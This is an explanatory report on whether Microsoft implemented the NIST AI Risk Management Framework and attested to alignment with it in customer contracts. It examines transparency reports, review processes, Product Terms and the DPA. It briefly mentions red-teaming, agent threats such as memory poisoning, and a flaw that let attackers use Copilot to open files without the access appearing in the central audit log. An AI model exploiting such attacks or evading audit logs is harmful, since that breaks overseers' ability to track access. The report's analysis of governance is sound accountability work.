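# Whether Microsoft implemented the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as it pledged in 2023

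## What Microsoft promised and what the framework asks for

Microsoft (2023) listed fourteen voluntary commitments on artificial intelligence (AI), including promises to implement the AI Risk Management Framework and to "attest to alignment with it to customers". The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and handling the risks of AI systems, released in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Implementing the framework means putting its outcomes into practice in the company's policies and work. Attesting to alignment means formally telling customers that the company is in line with it.

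The public record on the promise to implement is long, starting with Microsoft's transparency report of May 2024, but nearly all of it comes from Microsoft. The promise to attest is harder to check from outside because it depends on the wording of contracts, and the public can read Microsoft's standard terms but not the agreements it negotiates with individual customers. Both promises are also hard to assess because NIST never set a threshold for when a company counts as having implemented the framework.

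Microsoft announced the pledge on 21 July 2023, the same day the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted a common set of commitments on AI safety, security and trust. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra describes those commitments as non-binding. Microsoft also made commitments of its own, which its president, Brad Smith, described in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*. They included implementing the AI RMF and supporting a national registry of high-risk AI systems. Smith mentioned "broad-scale implementation" of the framework in half a sentence and did not mention attestation, which is covered in the detailed commitments he linked to.

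The pledge is item 4 of 14 in that paper, which gives it in a short form, partly quoted at the start, and a longer one. In the longer text Microsoft undertook to "ensure implementation of the AI RMF across Microsoft" and to "attest to alignment with the AI RMF in our contracts with customers". This goes well beyond what Smith's post offered, because it covers the whole company and puts the attestation in customer contracts. The commitment to attest is firmer than the commitment to implement. Microsoft says "we will" attest, but it only "will commit to moving forward" to ensure implementation, which is a promise of effort. The paper repeats the short form later as the first of Microsoft's cybersecurity commitments.

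The quotations above come from a copy of the paper dated 19 July 2023 and labelled "For public release". Microsoft later cited a copy dated 21 July in its response for the UK's AI Safety Summit. In the same response, Microsoft (2023) undertook to show "how we are realizing our commitment to implement" the framework, which confirms that the company still regarded the first promise as binding that autumn.

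### Two earlier versions of the promise

In *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper of 25 May, Microsoft had already told the White House that it would implement the AI RMF and would "work over the summer" to do so, for the benefit of all its AI services. No later version of the pledge has a timetable. The paper also described Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules its teams follow when they build AI systems, as "closely aligned with the framework already". If that was right, Microsoft could have attested to alignment on the day it made the pledge, and implementation has to mean more than a resemblance between two documents, because otherwise there was nothing left to do over the summer.

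Two weeks later, on 8 June, Microsoft (2023) first promised to "attest to how we are implementing" the AI RMF. The promise was part of its AI Assurance Program, one of three customer commitments it announced that day. The programme was meant to help customers meet legal and regulatory requirements for AI they run on Microsoft's platforms. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Floats AI Customer Commitments* treated the announcement as general statements of principle and noted that Microsoft had not described the programme in detail.

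The June and July promises use the same verb but commit Microsoft to largely different things. Microsoft could have kept the June promise by publishing an account of which teams use the framework, which of its outcomes they have reached, and what remains undone. Such an account could be honest even if the work was unfinished. In July Microsoft promised to state in a contract that it is aligned with the framework. A one-line clause would be enough for that. The clause would tell a customer much less than a good description of practice, but the customer could point to it if it turned out to be false.

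Microsoft could therefore keep either promise without keeping the other. A detailed white paper would satisfy only the June wording, and a bare contract clause would satisfy only the July wording.

### How NIST built the framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF. The agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Microsoft was one of the companies that took part. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) presents the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size and in any sector.

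The first part of NIST's document defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system works accurately and consistently, does not endanger people, property or the environment, and withstands attacks and failures. Someone is accountable for it, and the people who deal with it can get information about it. They can also find out how it produces its outputs and what those outputs mean. The system protects privacy and is fair, which includes managing harmful bias.

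The second part contains the core, which is what a company would implement. NIST divides the core's four functions into 19 categories and those into 72 subcategories, each of which is a numbered outcome.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | An example, in short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set rules, roles and a culture of risk management | 6 | 19 | Staff and partners receive training in AI risk |
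| Map | Identify a system's risks in the setting where people will use it | 5 | 18 | The organisation has defined how humans oversee the system |
| Measure | Assess those risks and track them over time | 4 | 22 | The organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks, and do it | 4 | 13 | Someone has the means and the duty to switch off a system that misbehaves |

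Govern applies to the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage can be done separately for each system. One set of company rules can therefore cover most of Govern at Microsoft, but the other three functions require new work on each of its many AI products, so good evidence about one product is of little use in judging another.

The subcategory Govern 1.6 is a representative example of what NIST means by an outcome. It reads "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", and adds that the organisation should resource them according to its own risk priorities. This describes a state of affairs without specifying how complete the inventory must be, how often anyone must update it or who may see it. A spreadsheet of the twenty largest products might be enough, and so might an automatic register of every model in the company. Microsoft made a matching promise in its July paper, to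 "maintain an internal inventory of AI systems", so for this outcome there is a named practice to look for, whereas the item on the AI RMF itself lists no practices.

NIST also allows for profiles, which are versions of the framework fitted to a particular use, sector or technology. The most relevant to Microsoft is the Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024, which, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, helps organisations identify risks specific to generative AI and proposes actions to address them. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Microsoft's pledge predates both. In it, Microsoft names the framework and mentions profiles only as work that NIST might do for government buyers, so not following the 2024 profile would not by itself break the pledge. It would still be odd for a company that sells generative AI to claim broad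 implementation while ignoring the guidance written for that technology.

### Why there is no pass mark

NIST says the actions in the framework's core "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may apply all of the categories and subcategories or select from among them, and NIST expects organisations to put the framework into operation "in varying degrees and capacities".

Even the outcomes that sound strict depend on choices the organisation makes. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation should demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry rule sets a level, the organisation defines a reasonable one itself. Two companies could therefore release the same system with the same known faults, and one could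 meet the outcome while the other failed it, only because it had set a higher tolerance.

This flexibility makes sense because a hospital and a video game maker face different dangers, and a small firm cannot do everything that Microsoft can. NIST does give some firm guidance. It writes, for example, that where a system presents unacceptable risk, such as imminent and significant harm, development and deployment should cease until the organisation can manage the risk. But the flexibility makes the framework a poor standard for judging a public promise. A company that has adopted ten of the outcomes and one that has adopted all 72 can both say that they implement the AI RMF without contradicting NIST's text.

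"Align" is looser still, since it can mean that a company's internal rules cover the same topics as the framework, whether or not its engineers follow them. Microsoft's paper does not specify whether the company, its Responsible AI Standard, or the product the customer is buying would be aligned. Microsoft seems to have recognized this ambiguity, at least for other suppliers, since its proposal that federal suppliers attest to their own alignment relied on a "minimum bar" that a new NIST office could set.

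The framework contains a tool that would have made the pledge easier to check. NIST describes a Current Profile, a record of how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a Target Profile, a record of the outcomes it wants to reach. Comparing the two shows the gaps. The commitments paper doesn't include a Target Profile. If Microsoft had attached one to its pledge in 2023, it would have defined for itself what "implement" meant.

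NIST lets users decide how far to apply the framework, but Microsoft narrowed that choice when it wrote "all our AI services" in May and "across Microsoft" in July. The pledge is therefore fairly definite about where Microsoft would apply the framework, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly.

### A framework under revision

The framework Microsoft promised to implement is also due to change. In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST had not finished by August 2026, when a notice above its *Executive Summary*, the online copy of the framework's opening pages, still read "A revised version is in progress". By 30 September NIST was using a new heading for its AI work, but its *Super intelligence* page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under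 its old name. Microsoft has therefore had only version 1.0 to work with since it made its pledge.

The revision could change the framework's core. The category Govern 3 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and one of its two outcomes is that a diverse team informs decisions about AI risk. Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, a subject close to climate change, though NIST has not announced what will happen to that measure. Under NIST's numbering, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one 2.0. Once either appears, a statement of alignment that names no version will be ambiguous, and a company could gain or lose alignment without changing its practices.

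### How to test the two promises

Since NIST supplies no pass mark, the tests have to come from Microsoft's own wording and from the structure of the core.

One test of implementation is how much of the company the evidence covers, since Microsoft promised to act across all of it. A case study of a single product is evidence only for that product. The other test is how many of the framework's 72 outcomes match a practice Microsoft has described. A report arranged under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage is weak evidence of this, because almost any safety work fits under one of the four. An outcome-by-outcome list would be much stronger evidence, particularly if it identified gaps.

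To meet the attestation pledge, Microsoft itself has to make a statement about the AI RMF to its customers. The pledge does not require an outside auditor, and an auditor's certificate for a different standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, would not automatically fulfil it. The stricter July wording also requires the statement to be in customers' contracts, so a blog post, web page or yearly report would not count unless a contract incorporates it by reference.

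## What Microsoft reported about putting the framework into practice

Microsoft first reported on the work within months of the pledge, using the framework's vocabulary in its response for the UK's AI Safety Summit. It repeated the commitment in comments to NIST under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI (Executive Order 14110). Most of the evidence is in the transparency reports it published in May 2024, June 2025 and September 2026.

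### How Microsoft described its use of the framework

Microsoft wrote in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) that it had created a new approach to governing generative AI releases, which "builds on" its Responsible AI Standard and the AI RMF. It also said that during 2023 it had drawn up requirements for generative AI that "align with the core functions" of the framework. Microsoft did not give the month, so it is unclear whether the requirements came before the July pledge or in response to it. The report's foreword mentions a different promise from July 2023, to publish a yearly report on responsible AI.

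Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has a single sentence on the framework, in which the company writes that "we leverage the AI Risk Management Framework" when developing and deploying new generative AI. A footnote links to NIST's website. The report does not mention the July 2023 pledge. Microsoft did report on other promises that year. For example, it printed all eight commitments of an industry accord on the 2024 elections and described what it had done about deceptive AI content.

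Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) makes a broader claim, that the company aligns its work with the four functions across all the AI it develops, releases and operates. Its main chapter covers Govern, Map, Measure and Manage in that order, then adds a step for release decisions and a further round of the last three functions after release. The report does not mention the 2023 pledge either.

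These statements cover only the framework's four functions. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report maps Microsoft's practices to NIST's 72 subcategories, though the company may have done this without including the result. To test its rewritten Standard, Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws and regulations. Checking the Standard against the subcategories, which are short outcomes, should be easier.

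### What Microsoft does under each function

The evidence is strongest for Govern. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard dates from 2019, and the company published a revised version in 2022. Microsoft rewrote the Standard in 2025–26, drawing on more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. According to Microsoft, one chapter now covers the AI it develops and another covers AI applications it deploys from other companies. Core requirements to map, measure and manage risk apply to all models, platform services and applications, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) or chatbots that hold personal conversations.

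Three of the framework's functions therefore now organise the rules that Microsoft's engineers must follow. This is better evidence of implementation than the chapter headings of a public report. But in the 2026 report Microsoft describes the new Standard's structure without reproducing its requirements, so readers can't compare them one by one with NIST's outcomes from the report alone.

Several bodies enforce the Standard. A Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents who, Microsoft said in 2025, are accountable for whether their groups follow the policies. Below them, division leads and "champions" help product teams apply the rules. The Office of Responsible AI develops policy and runs the review of high-risk uses, and a committee of the board receives regular reports. By January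 2025, 99 percent of employees had completed a conduct course that included responsible AI. These arrangements fit NIST's outcomes on roles, accountability and training fairly well.

For the Map function, Microsoft reported in 2024 that work on a generative application begins with an impact assessment, in which the team identifies possible harms and ways to reduce them. Teams also review privacy and security and carry out red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. By 2026 the company had a central catalogue of dozens of risks and a new method for analysing threats to agents. The method covers agents that misuse their tools, gain permissions they should not have, or act on false information that an attacker has planted in their memory.

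Under Measure, Microsoft described an automated process in which one AI model plays a hostile user and holds many conversations with the system under test. Another model then labels the system's answers according to policies written by human experts, and staff compare some of these labels with human ones. Microsoft calculates the share of harmful answers and uses it to decide which safeguards to add.

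The 2025 report includes a good example from testing Phi-4, a family of small Microsoft models. Testers checked whether a model that accepts speech would guess sensitive facts about people from their voices. It did so in 27 percent of test prompts, most often guessing personality or country of origin. After the team added an instruction not to make such guesses, the rate fell to 0.4 percent. This is strong evidence for one risk in one model, because the report gives the failure rate before and after the fix.

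The 2026 report has less of this kind of evidence. Its case studies of an image generator, a workplace agent and a health assistant include no failure rates. For the workplace agent, Copilot Cowork, Microsoft writes only that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", without saying higher than what. Microsoft also describes in the report how its own researchers found serious weaknesses in common red-teaming metrics and in tests where one AI model judges another. Its measurement process relies partly on such judging, so an unexplained statement that a product did well in testing deserves some caution.

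The Manage function covers safeguards. The fullest example in the 2026 report is MAI-Image-1, a model that generates images from text. The team first tested it without filters and found that it could produce some harmful images. They then turned on filters for prompts and images, and added detectors where further tests revealed gaps. They also found that the model might include children when the user had not explicitly asked for them, for instance in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless images. They identified a risk, tested for it and changed the product, as the framework intends, although Microsoft chose which example to report.

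### The number of reviews

Microsoft reviews generative AI products and features before release. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and a tool uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. A separate Sensitive Uses review covers any kind of AI that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

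Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases from July 2025 to June 2026. It reported more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024. The 450 Sensitive Uses cases are about a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. More than 30 percent of the 450 involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 percent were systems built for particular customers.

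The figures show that Microsoft runs a large-scale review process, which it would not need if it had only adopted NIST's terms. Microsoft does not publish the total number of AI products and features it released, so the figures do not show how much of the company the process covers. It also does not report how many releases the reviewers stopped, delayed or changed, so the count of 2,500 cases does not show how strict the reviews were.

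Microsoft's 2026 report is unclear about what the company counted. Microsoft writes in one passage that it "assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases", but in another it describes nearly 2,500 cases that teams submitted for expert guidance. These could be different counts, because a submitted case may not have been fully reviewed and a reviewed product may never be released to the public.

The company's central AI Red Team works on a much smaller scale, with 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. That is very roughly one operation for every 20 to 25 generative AI cases, although the periods differ and one operation may cover several products. The central team probably did not test most products, but product teams also do their own red teaming, so those products may still have been tested.

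Microsoft appears to have the data to show how much of the company its responsible AI process covers. Microsoft said in 2025 that an internal dashboard, launched in September 2024, tracks which parts of the company have begun using its responsible AI workflow tool and whether they have completed the requirements. A completion rate for each division would be far more informative than a count of reviews, but Microsoft did not publish a rate for each division or for the whole company in its 2025 or 2026 report.

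### How much of the company the evidence covers

Microsoft pledged to implement the framework "across Microsoft", but its 2024 and 2025 statements about the AI RMF concern only generative AI. Microsoft also makes older kinds of AI, which classify, predict or recognise things. The Responsible AI Standard applied to those systems too, and Microsoft reviewed at least some of the high-risk ones, since 23 percent of the Sensitive Uses consultations in 2024 did not focus on generative AI. It has published much less about how teams handle ordinary systems of this kind.

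Microsoft's rules had a clearer gap on AI that it gets from others. NIST's core has a category on third-party risk, Govern 6, and the framework is meant for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. In 2024 Microsoft already required its teams to review the available information about any ready-made generative model before building on it. But the Standard, the company's main rulebook, had no chapter on deploying complete third-party applications until the rewrite of 2025–26, more than two years after the pledge. Until then, Sensitive Uses reviews could cover the riskiest cases.

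Under the new chapter, teams must check whether a planned use is sensitive or prohibited and record the application in an internal register. They must also assess the risks, arrange human oversight and prepare a plan for incidents. These sensible requirements correspond to several of NIST's outcomes, but there is no public example of a team following them. The 2026 report's four case studies of Microsoft using AI in its own business all concern Microsoft's own products, and Microsoft acknowledges that the chapter does not yet apply to those.

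Microsoft is also still introducing parts of the new system. It began using new documentation templates for applications and platform services in 2026 and had published 20 documents based on them by the time of the report. It gives no date by which every team must meet the rewritten Standard. The evidence of company-wide implementation is better in 2026 than in 2024, but some of that evidence is rules Microsoft wrote only recently.

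### Four outcomes as an example

Microsoft's recent reports do not map its practices to NIST's outcomes, so readers have to match them themselves. Four subcategories, one from each function, show how much a reader can establish this way.

**Govern 1.6** concerns the inventory of AI systems. Microsoft's 2026 report refers to "existing AI model and service inventories" and to the register for third-party applications. A review that the company described in 2025 is indirect evidence of an inventory. To check products already on the market for uses that the EU's AI Act prohibits, Microsoft sent engineering teams a questionnaire through its central tools, which would be hard to do thoroughly without some list of systems. Microsoft very likely meets this outcome in some form, but it has not published how many systems its inventories cover.

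**Map 1.5** asks the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerances. The evidence that Microsoft does this is weaker. Teams that deploy third-party applications must record the risk that remains after safeguards and their reasons for going ahead, and Microsoft bans some uses outright. A separate public policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers the most dangerous capabilities of advanced models. But recording the remaining risk is different from deciding beforehand how much is acceptable. For ordinary products, Microsoft says it reduces risks "to an acceptable level" without explaining what that level is. The stricter filter on MAI-Image-1 suggests a low tolerance for risks to children, but an outsider can only infer this from the result.

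**Measure 1.3** calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. It is the best documented of the four measures. Microsoft describes its AI Red Team as independent of product teams and reports that in 2024 the team tested every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models. In the year before the 2026 report, the company also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as biological and cyber weapons. Because NIST accepts internal experts, Microsoft's account fits the measure well for high-risk products. However, the company does not list which products the outsiders tested or what they found.

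Under **Manage 4.3**, an organisation should communicate incidents and errors to the relevant people, including affected communities, and should follow and document a process for tracking, responding to and recovering from them. Microsoft has plenty of evidence of such a process. It has written incident playbooks on 13 topics, and staff rehearse them. In 2025 its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. When the company confirms a fault in one AI service, it also checks other services that use similar models. There is much less evidence of communication. Microsoft publishes a chart of cases by type, which it warns is "directional rather than precise", but no list of incidents and no account of whom it informed.

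In each of the four examples, Microsoft can point to a relevant practice, which gives its claim of alignment some support. But it leaves out the details that would show how well the practice works, such as how much the inventory covers or what level of risk Microsoft considers acceptable. NIST does not require companies to publish these details, and their absence does not prove that Microsoft failed to meet the outcomes.

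### A fault found by outsiders

One incident in the 2026 report is a better test of the process than the case studies, because Microsoft did not plan it. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without the access appearing in Microsoft 365's central audit log, which companies use to check who has seen their documents. Microsoft lists audit logging as a safeguard under Manage, so the fault was in the risk controls themselves.

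Microsoft had a second logging system that did record the activity. The company searched more than 90 million security logs to determine the extent of the problem and identify customers who might be affected. It found no evidence of harm and no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the fault, and it repaired the log. It later used the second system to speed up other investigations.

The response was thorough, and it supports Microsoft's claim that it manages risks after release. The incident reflects less well on the work before release, since outsiders noticed a fault that Microsoft's checks had missed. The account also has the same gap as under Manage 4.3, because Microsoft does not say when the fault appeared, how long it lasted or whether it told the customers it had identified.

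### Outside assessments

Other outside evidence is limited. In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, government bodies that test AI models. The agreements let evaluators examine how Microsoft's models behave when someone tries to misuse them. This makes independent criticism possible, but Microsoft includes no results.

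The 2025 report includes an outside score. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, built a safety test called AILuminate with 24,000 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard. A version of Microsoft's Phi 3.5 received "very good", the second-highest of five grades. Microsoft notes that its own experts belong to the group behind the test, but that no model in the initial round had seen the prompts in advance. The grade is useful evidence about the answers of one English-language chat model. But a company could earn it without using the AI RMF, so it is very weak evidence of whether Microsoft implemented the framework across its business.

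## Whether Microsoft attested to customers in its contracts

In July 2023 Microsoft promised to attest to its alignment with the AI RMF in its contracts with customers. Two editions of the standard terms for its online services, one from August 2024 and one from the summer of 2026, include its general clauses on AI but mention neither the framework nor NIST. Microsoft does tell customers on a public web page that its work aligns with the framework, so whether it kept the promise depends largely on whether such a page can substitute for a contract clause.

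### How a promise reaches a customer

A business that buys Microsoft's cloud services under its standard Customer Agreement accepts general terms, the Product Terms, the Data Protection Addendum (DPA) and service-level agreements, which cover matters such as uptime. The Product Terms are the published rules for each product, and the agreement incorporates them by reference, without a separate signature. The DPA covers how Microsoft handles and protects customers' data, and it prevails if it conflicts with the other terms.

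Amendments can add promises. Some are standard, such as those for Swiss data protection and for customers with duties of professional secrecy, which the reseller Bechtle lists in *Standard amendmends to the Microsoft Customer Agreement*. Microsoft negotiates others privately. It could attest to the AI RMF in any of these documents, but the Product Terms or the DPA would be the natural place, because the pledge refers to "our contracts with customers" and not just to contracts with a few customers who ask.

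The terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription stay the same until the subscription ends, although Microsoft can add terms for new features. An attestation in the Product Terms would therefore last at least as long as the subscription, whereas Microsoft can change a web page at any time.

### What an attestation clause would need

A useful clause would commit Microsoft itself, name the AI RMF and its version, and identify the services it covers. It would also have to define "alignment", since NIST sets no threshold. Microsoft could do this by attaching a list of the NIST outcomes it says it meets. Without such a list, a customer would find it hard to prove the clause false.

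Even a contract clause without details would give customers more assurance than a sentence in a yearly report, because they could rely on it when choosing a supplier and claim breach of contract if it were untrue, subject to the agreement's limits on liability.

The DPA shows how much contract wording can matter. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026), the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse accepted Microsoft 365 in November 2025 after three years of negotiation over seven deficiencies in Microsoft's earlier data agreements. One was too little warning about new subprocessors, the outside companies that process data for Microsoft. Microsoft responded by committing to six months' notice for most of them. A customer who objects to a new subprocessor can end the affected subscription without penalty, but Microsoft's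 statements about the AI RMF come with no comparable remedy.

Microsoft also has experience with formal attestations, because it requires them from its own suppliers. Its *FY26 SSPA Program Guide* requires some suppliers that handle confidential data to attest that they meet Microsoft's data protection requirements. Those that handle highly confidential data must also provide independent assurance, either an outside assessment or a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard.

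### Which standards the terms name

The software company Aucotec's website has dated copies of Microsoft's *Product Terms* (2024), published on 1 August 2024, and *Product Terms* (2026), published on 1 May 2026. Microsoft's site has a slightly later text, *For Online Services*, which includes wording that Microsoft added on 15 June 2026.

The Product Terms do name other standards. In both dated editions, Microsoft states that each core online service "complies with the control standards and frameworks shown in the table below". The table has one column for SOC 1, an outside auditor's report on a company's controls over financial reporting, and one for SOC 2, a similar report on controls over matters such as security. Most services have a "Yes" in both columns, but Microsoft writes that coverage varies for Azure's core services and one security service.

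This table is very close to what Microsoft promised for the AI RMF, since it is Microsoft's own statement, in a contract, about named services. Adding a third column for the AI RMF would have been enough to keep the promise. Between the two editions, Microsoft expanded the table from 13 rows to 16 but added no AI standard. All three new rows are for AI products: Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, Copilot for Sales, and Dragon Copilot, an assistant for healthcare staff.

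The DPA appears to follow the same pattern. In the May 2026 Product Terms, Microsoft refers to the DPA's statement of compliance with ISO 27001, ISO 27002 and ISO 27018, which cover information security and personal data in public clouds. PPC Land lists the same three standards in its account of the DPA edition of 22 May 2026. That edition also introduced a rule that lets Microsoft give only 30 days' notice of a new subprocessor that supports AI functions, although customers can disable it until at least six months after the notice. The rule concerns suppliers' access to data, not how Microsoft manages the risks of its AI systems.

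The evidence on the DPA is weaker than the evidence on the Product Terms because it comes from descriptions of the addendum. Those descriptions predate the November 2026 edition, which Microsoft lists as current, so that edition could refer to the AI RMF.

### Whom the AI clauses bind

Most of the AI clauses in the summer 2026 terms for online services put duties on the customer.

| Subject | Who has the duty | What the clause requires |
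|---|---|---|
| Responsible use | Customer | Follow Microsoft's acceptable use policy and its code of conduct for AI services |
| Applications and agents the customer builds | Customer | Take responsibility for their design, development and use |
| Uses where a failure could kill or injure someone | Customer | Bear the risk and cover Microsoft's costs if someone sues |
| Training on customer data | Microsoft | Not train generative foundation models on it without the customer's documented instructions |
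| Training on AI output | Customer | Not use output to build AI that closely resembles Microsoft's, with some exceptions |
| Copyright claims over AI output | Microsoft | Defend the customer, if the customer meets certain conditions |

The clause on dangerous uses goes furthest, requiring the customer to cover Microsoft's costs even for claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently. Suppliers often limit their liability this way, and the clause does not show that Microsoft manages risk badly. But it makes the customer responsible for the consequences without any assurance about how Microsoft handled the risk beforehand, which is the opposite of what an attestation would do.

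Microsoft sets rules for customers in the section "Responsible Use of Microsoft AI Services", although the title could suggest a promise by Microsoft about responsible AI. It reserves the right to limit customers' access if they break the rules. It also writes that it "may run automated classifiers" to detect violations, which allows it to operate safeguards but does not commit it to doing so.

The 2024 clause was similar but covered only generative AI services. An older copy of Microsoft's *For Online Services*, from about the same time, also puts the duty on the customer. Microsoft has since extended the clause to its AI services in general and, in July 2025, added text on applications and agents that customers build. It has therefore revised its AI terms several times since the pledge and could have included the attestation when it did.

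The copyright promise shows how quickly Microsoft can put an AI commitment into its contracts. According to the change log in the 2024 edition, Microsoft added its Copilot Copyright Commitment to the terms on 1 October 2023, about ten weeks after the AI RMF pledge. It extended the commitment to the Azure OpenAI Service in December 2023 and to Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, in June 2025.

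### How far the search reaches

The change logs in the two dated editions cover September 2023 to August 2024 and June 2025 to May 2026. Neither NIST nor the AI RMF appears in any entry. Some entries are vague, such as one from November 2023 about "general updates" to the generative AI terms, but neither name appears in the online services terms of the resulting 2024 text. The logs do not cover September 2024 to May 2025. A general clause added in those months should still appear in the summer 2026 terms unless Microsoft had removed it.

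In the most recent change, on 15 November 2026, Microsoft clarified the responsible-use clause "for Output Content and Third-Party examples" (*Summary of Changes*, 2026). That description does not suggest an attestation, though it only summarises the new wording.

Microsoft may also have attested to the AI RMF in a narrower clause, either in the Product Terms entry for a single service or in an amendment for a particular industry. The Product Terms run to more than 160 pages in the 2024 edition and more than 170 in the 2026 edition, and most of those pages are entries for individual products. A narrower clause would be valuable to the customers it covered, but it would fall short of a general promise about Microsoft's contracts.

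### The June 2023 promise

In June 2023 Microsoft promised to attest, through its AI Assurance Program, to how it was implementing the AI RMF. Its 2025 transparency report discussed its AI customer commitments again, but focused on copyright protection, meetings with customers and help with the EU's AI Act. The report's one sentence on the AI RMF does not explain how Microsoft was implementing the framework. The help with the AI Act fits the program's original purpose, so Microsoft may have continued some of that work without using the program's name. The name does not appear in Microsoft's summer 2026 terms for online services or on its assurance page about AI, where customers might expect to find it.

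Microsoft has come closer to keeping its June promise than its July one. Its 2026 transparency report publicly describes how the company applies the AI RMF, in a chapter arranged by the framework's four functions. The report is not labeled an attestation, and it came more than three years after the promise.

### What Microsoft tells customers outside the contract

The closest thing to an attestation on Microsoft's customer pages is in *Artificial Intelligence overview*, part of the company's compliance documentation. A copy from March 2026 describes a development cycle with "four core functions that align with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", with a paragraph each on what Microsoft does under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The description applies only to generative AI applications and does not go into NIST's 72 outcomes.

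On the same page, Microsoft summarises what the Product Terms cover under five headings: the use of customer data, acceptable use, the division of responsibilities, the services included, and transparency. The summary does not list alignment with the AI RMF. This omission is useful evidence because the page discusses the AI RMF alongside the Product Terms, which made it a natural place to tell customers about any attestation in their contracts.

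Microsoft also writes there that the Product Terms clarify who is responsible for what, and that for services such as Copilot the company manages "embedded safety systems". The summer 2026 terms for online services contain no clause committing Microsoft to run such systems. They mention safety systems mainly in the copyright clause, which requires customers not to disable them. Terms for individual products may add more, but the web page's description is broader than the general contract terms.

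Another possible place for an attestation is the Service Trust Portal, where Microsoft keeps audit reports and compliance documents for customers. In a September 2024 guide to the portal, Microsoft lists nine groups of certifications, regulations and standards, including ISO, SOC and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. None of the nine is for the AI RMF. A separate group, "AI Resources", has documents on compliance, security and privacy in products such as Copilot.

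Customers must log in and accept a non-disclosure agreement to see some files on the portal. Microsoft could therefore have given them a signed letter about the AI RMF that outsiders cannot see. Such a letter would attest to customers and satisfy the short form of the pledge, but it would satisfy the longer form only if the contract referred to it.

### The proposal for federal suppliers

In the same July 2023 paper, Microsoft proposed that the US government require attestations from its suppliers. Under the proposal, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, would tell agencies to buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from suppliers that had attested to implementing the AI RMF to a minimum level. Microsoft compared this to the self-attestations the government already used for cybersecurity. It separately suggested that federal officials draft voluntary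 contract language requiring suppliers to take a baseline set of actions in line with the framework.

The proposal helps to explain what Microsoft meant by attestation. Microsoft expected someone to define the level a supplier had to reach, and it expected buyers to refuse to buy from a supplier that had not attested to reaching it. Microsoft did not require an outside audit, so a supplier's own word would have been enough, provided it attested to the defined level and did not just make a general remark about alignment.

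Finding out whether federal purchasing rules adopted the idea between 2024 and 2026 would require a separate check. If they did, government customers might hold attestations that other customers lack. Microsoft's obligation to those other customers would be the same either way, because the company did not make its pledge conditional on a federal rule.

### Whether public statements are enough

Microsoft has arguably kept its word. The short form of the pledge commits Microsoft only to attest "to customers" and does not mention contracts. Microsoft's assurance page is written for customers and states that the company's development cycle aligns with the AI RMF. The 2026 transparency report extends the claim to all the AI that Microsoft develops, releases and operates. A public statement also reaches every customer, including small ones that could never negotiate a contract clause. A company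 that publishes false claims about its products can face legal consequences even if no contract repeats them.

The wording of the pledge suggests that a public statement is not enough to satisfy it. In the longer text, which is headed as further detail on the commitments, Microsoft specifies that the attestation will be "in our contracts with customers". Those words would have no effect if a web page were enough. Microsoft also described its Responsible AI Standard as "closely aligned" with the AI RMF in the sentence before the promise, so if public statements counted, it would have kept the promise as soon as it made it.

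A web page could count as an attestation if the contract incorporated it. Microsoft's summer 2026 terms already create obligations by linking to other pages, including the code of conduct for AI services and a list of safeguards that customers must use to qualify for copyright protection. The terms for online services don't link to the assurance page or the transparency reports in this way. Adding such a link would be a small change, but it would let customers hold Microsoft to a description that it can now revise freely.

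The public evidence suggests that Microsoft has not kept the July promise in its standard terms, though some doubt remains about the latest DPA and the entries for individual products. Some customers' private agreements may include the attestation. If they do, Microsoft could show it by publishing the clause without naming any customer.

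## Whether outside certification does the work of the promised attestation

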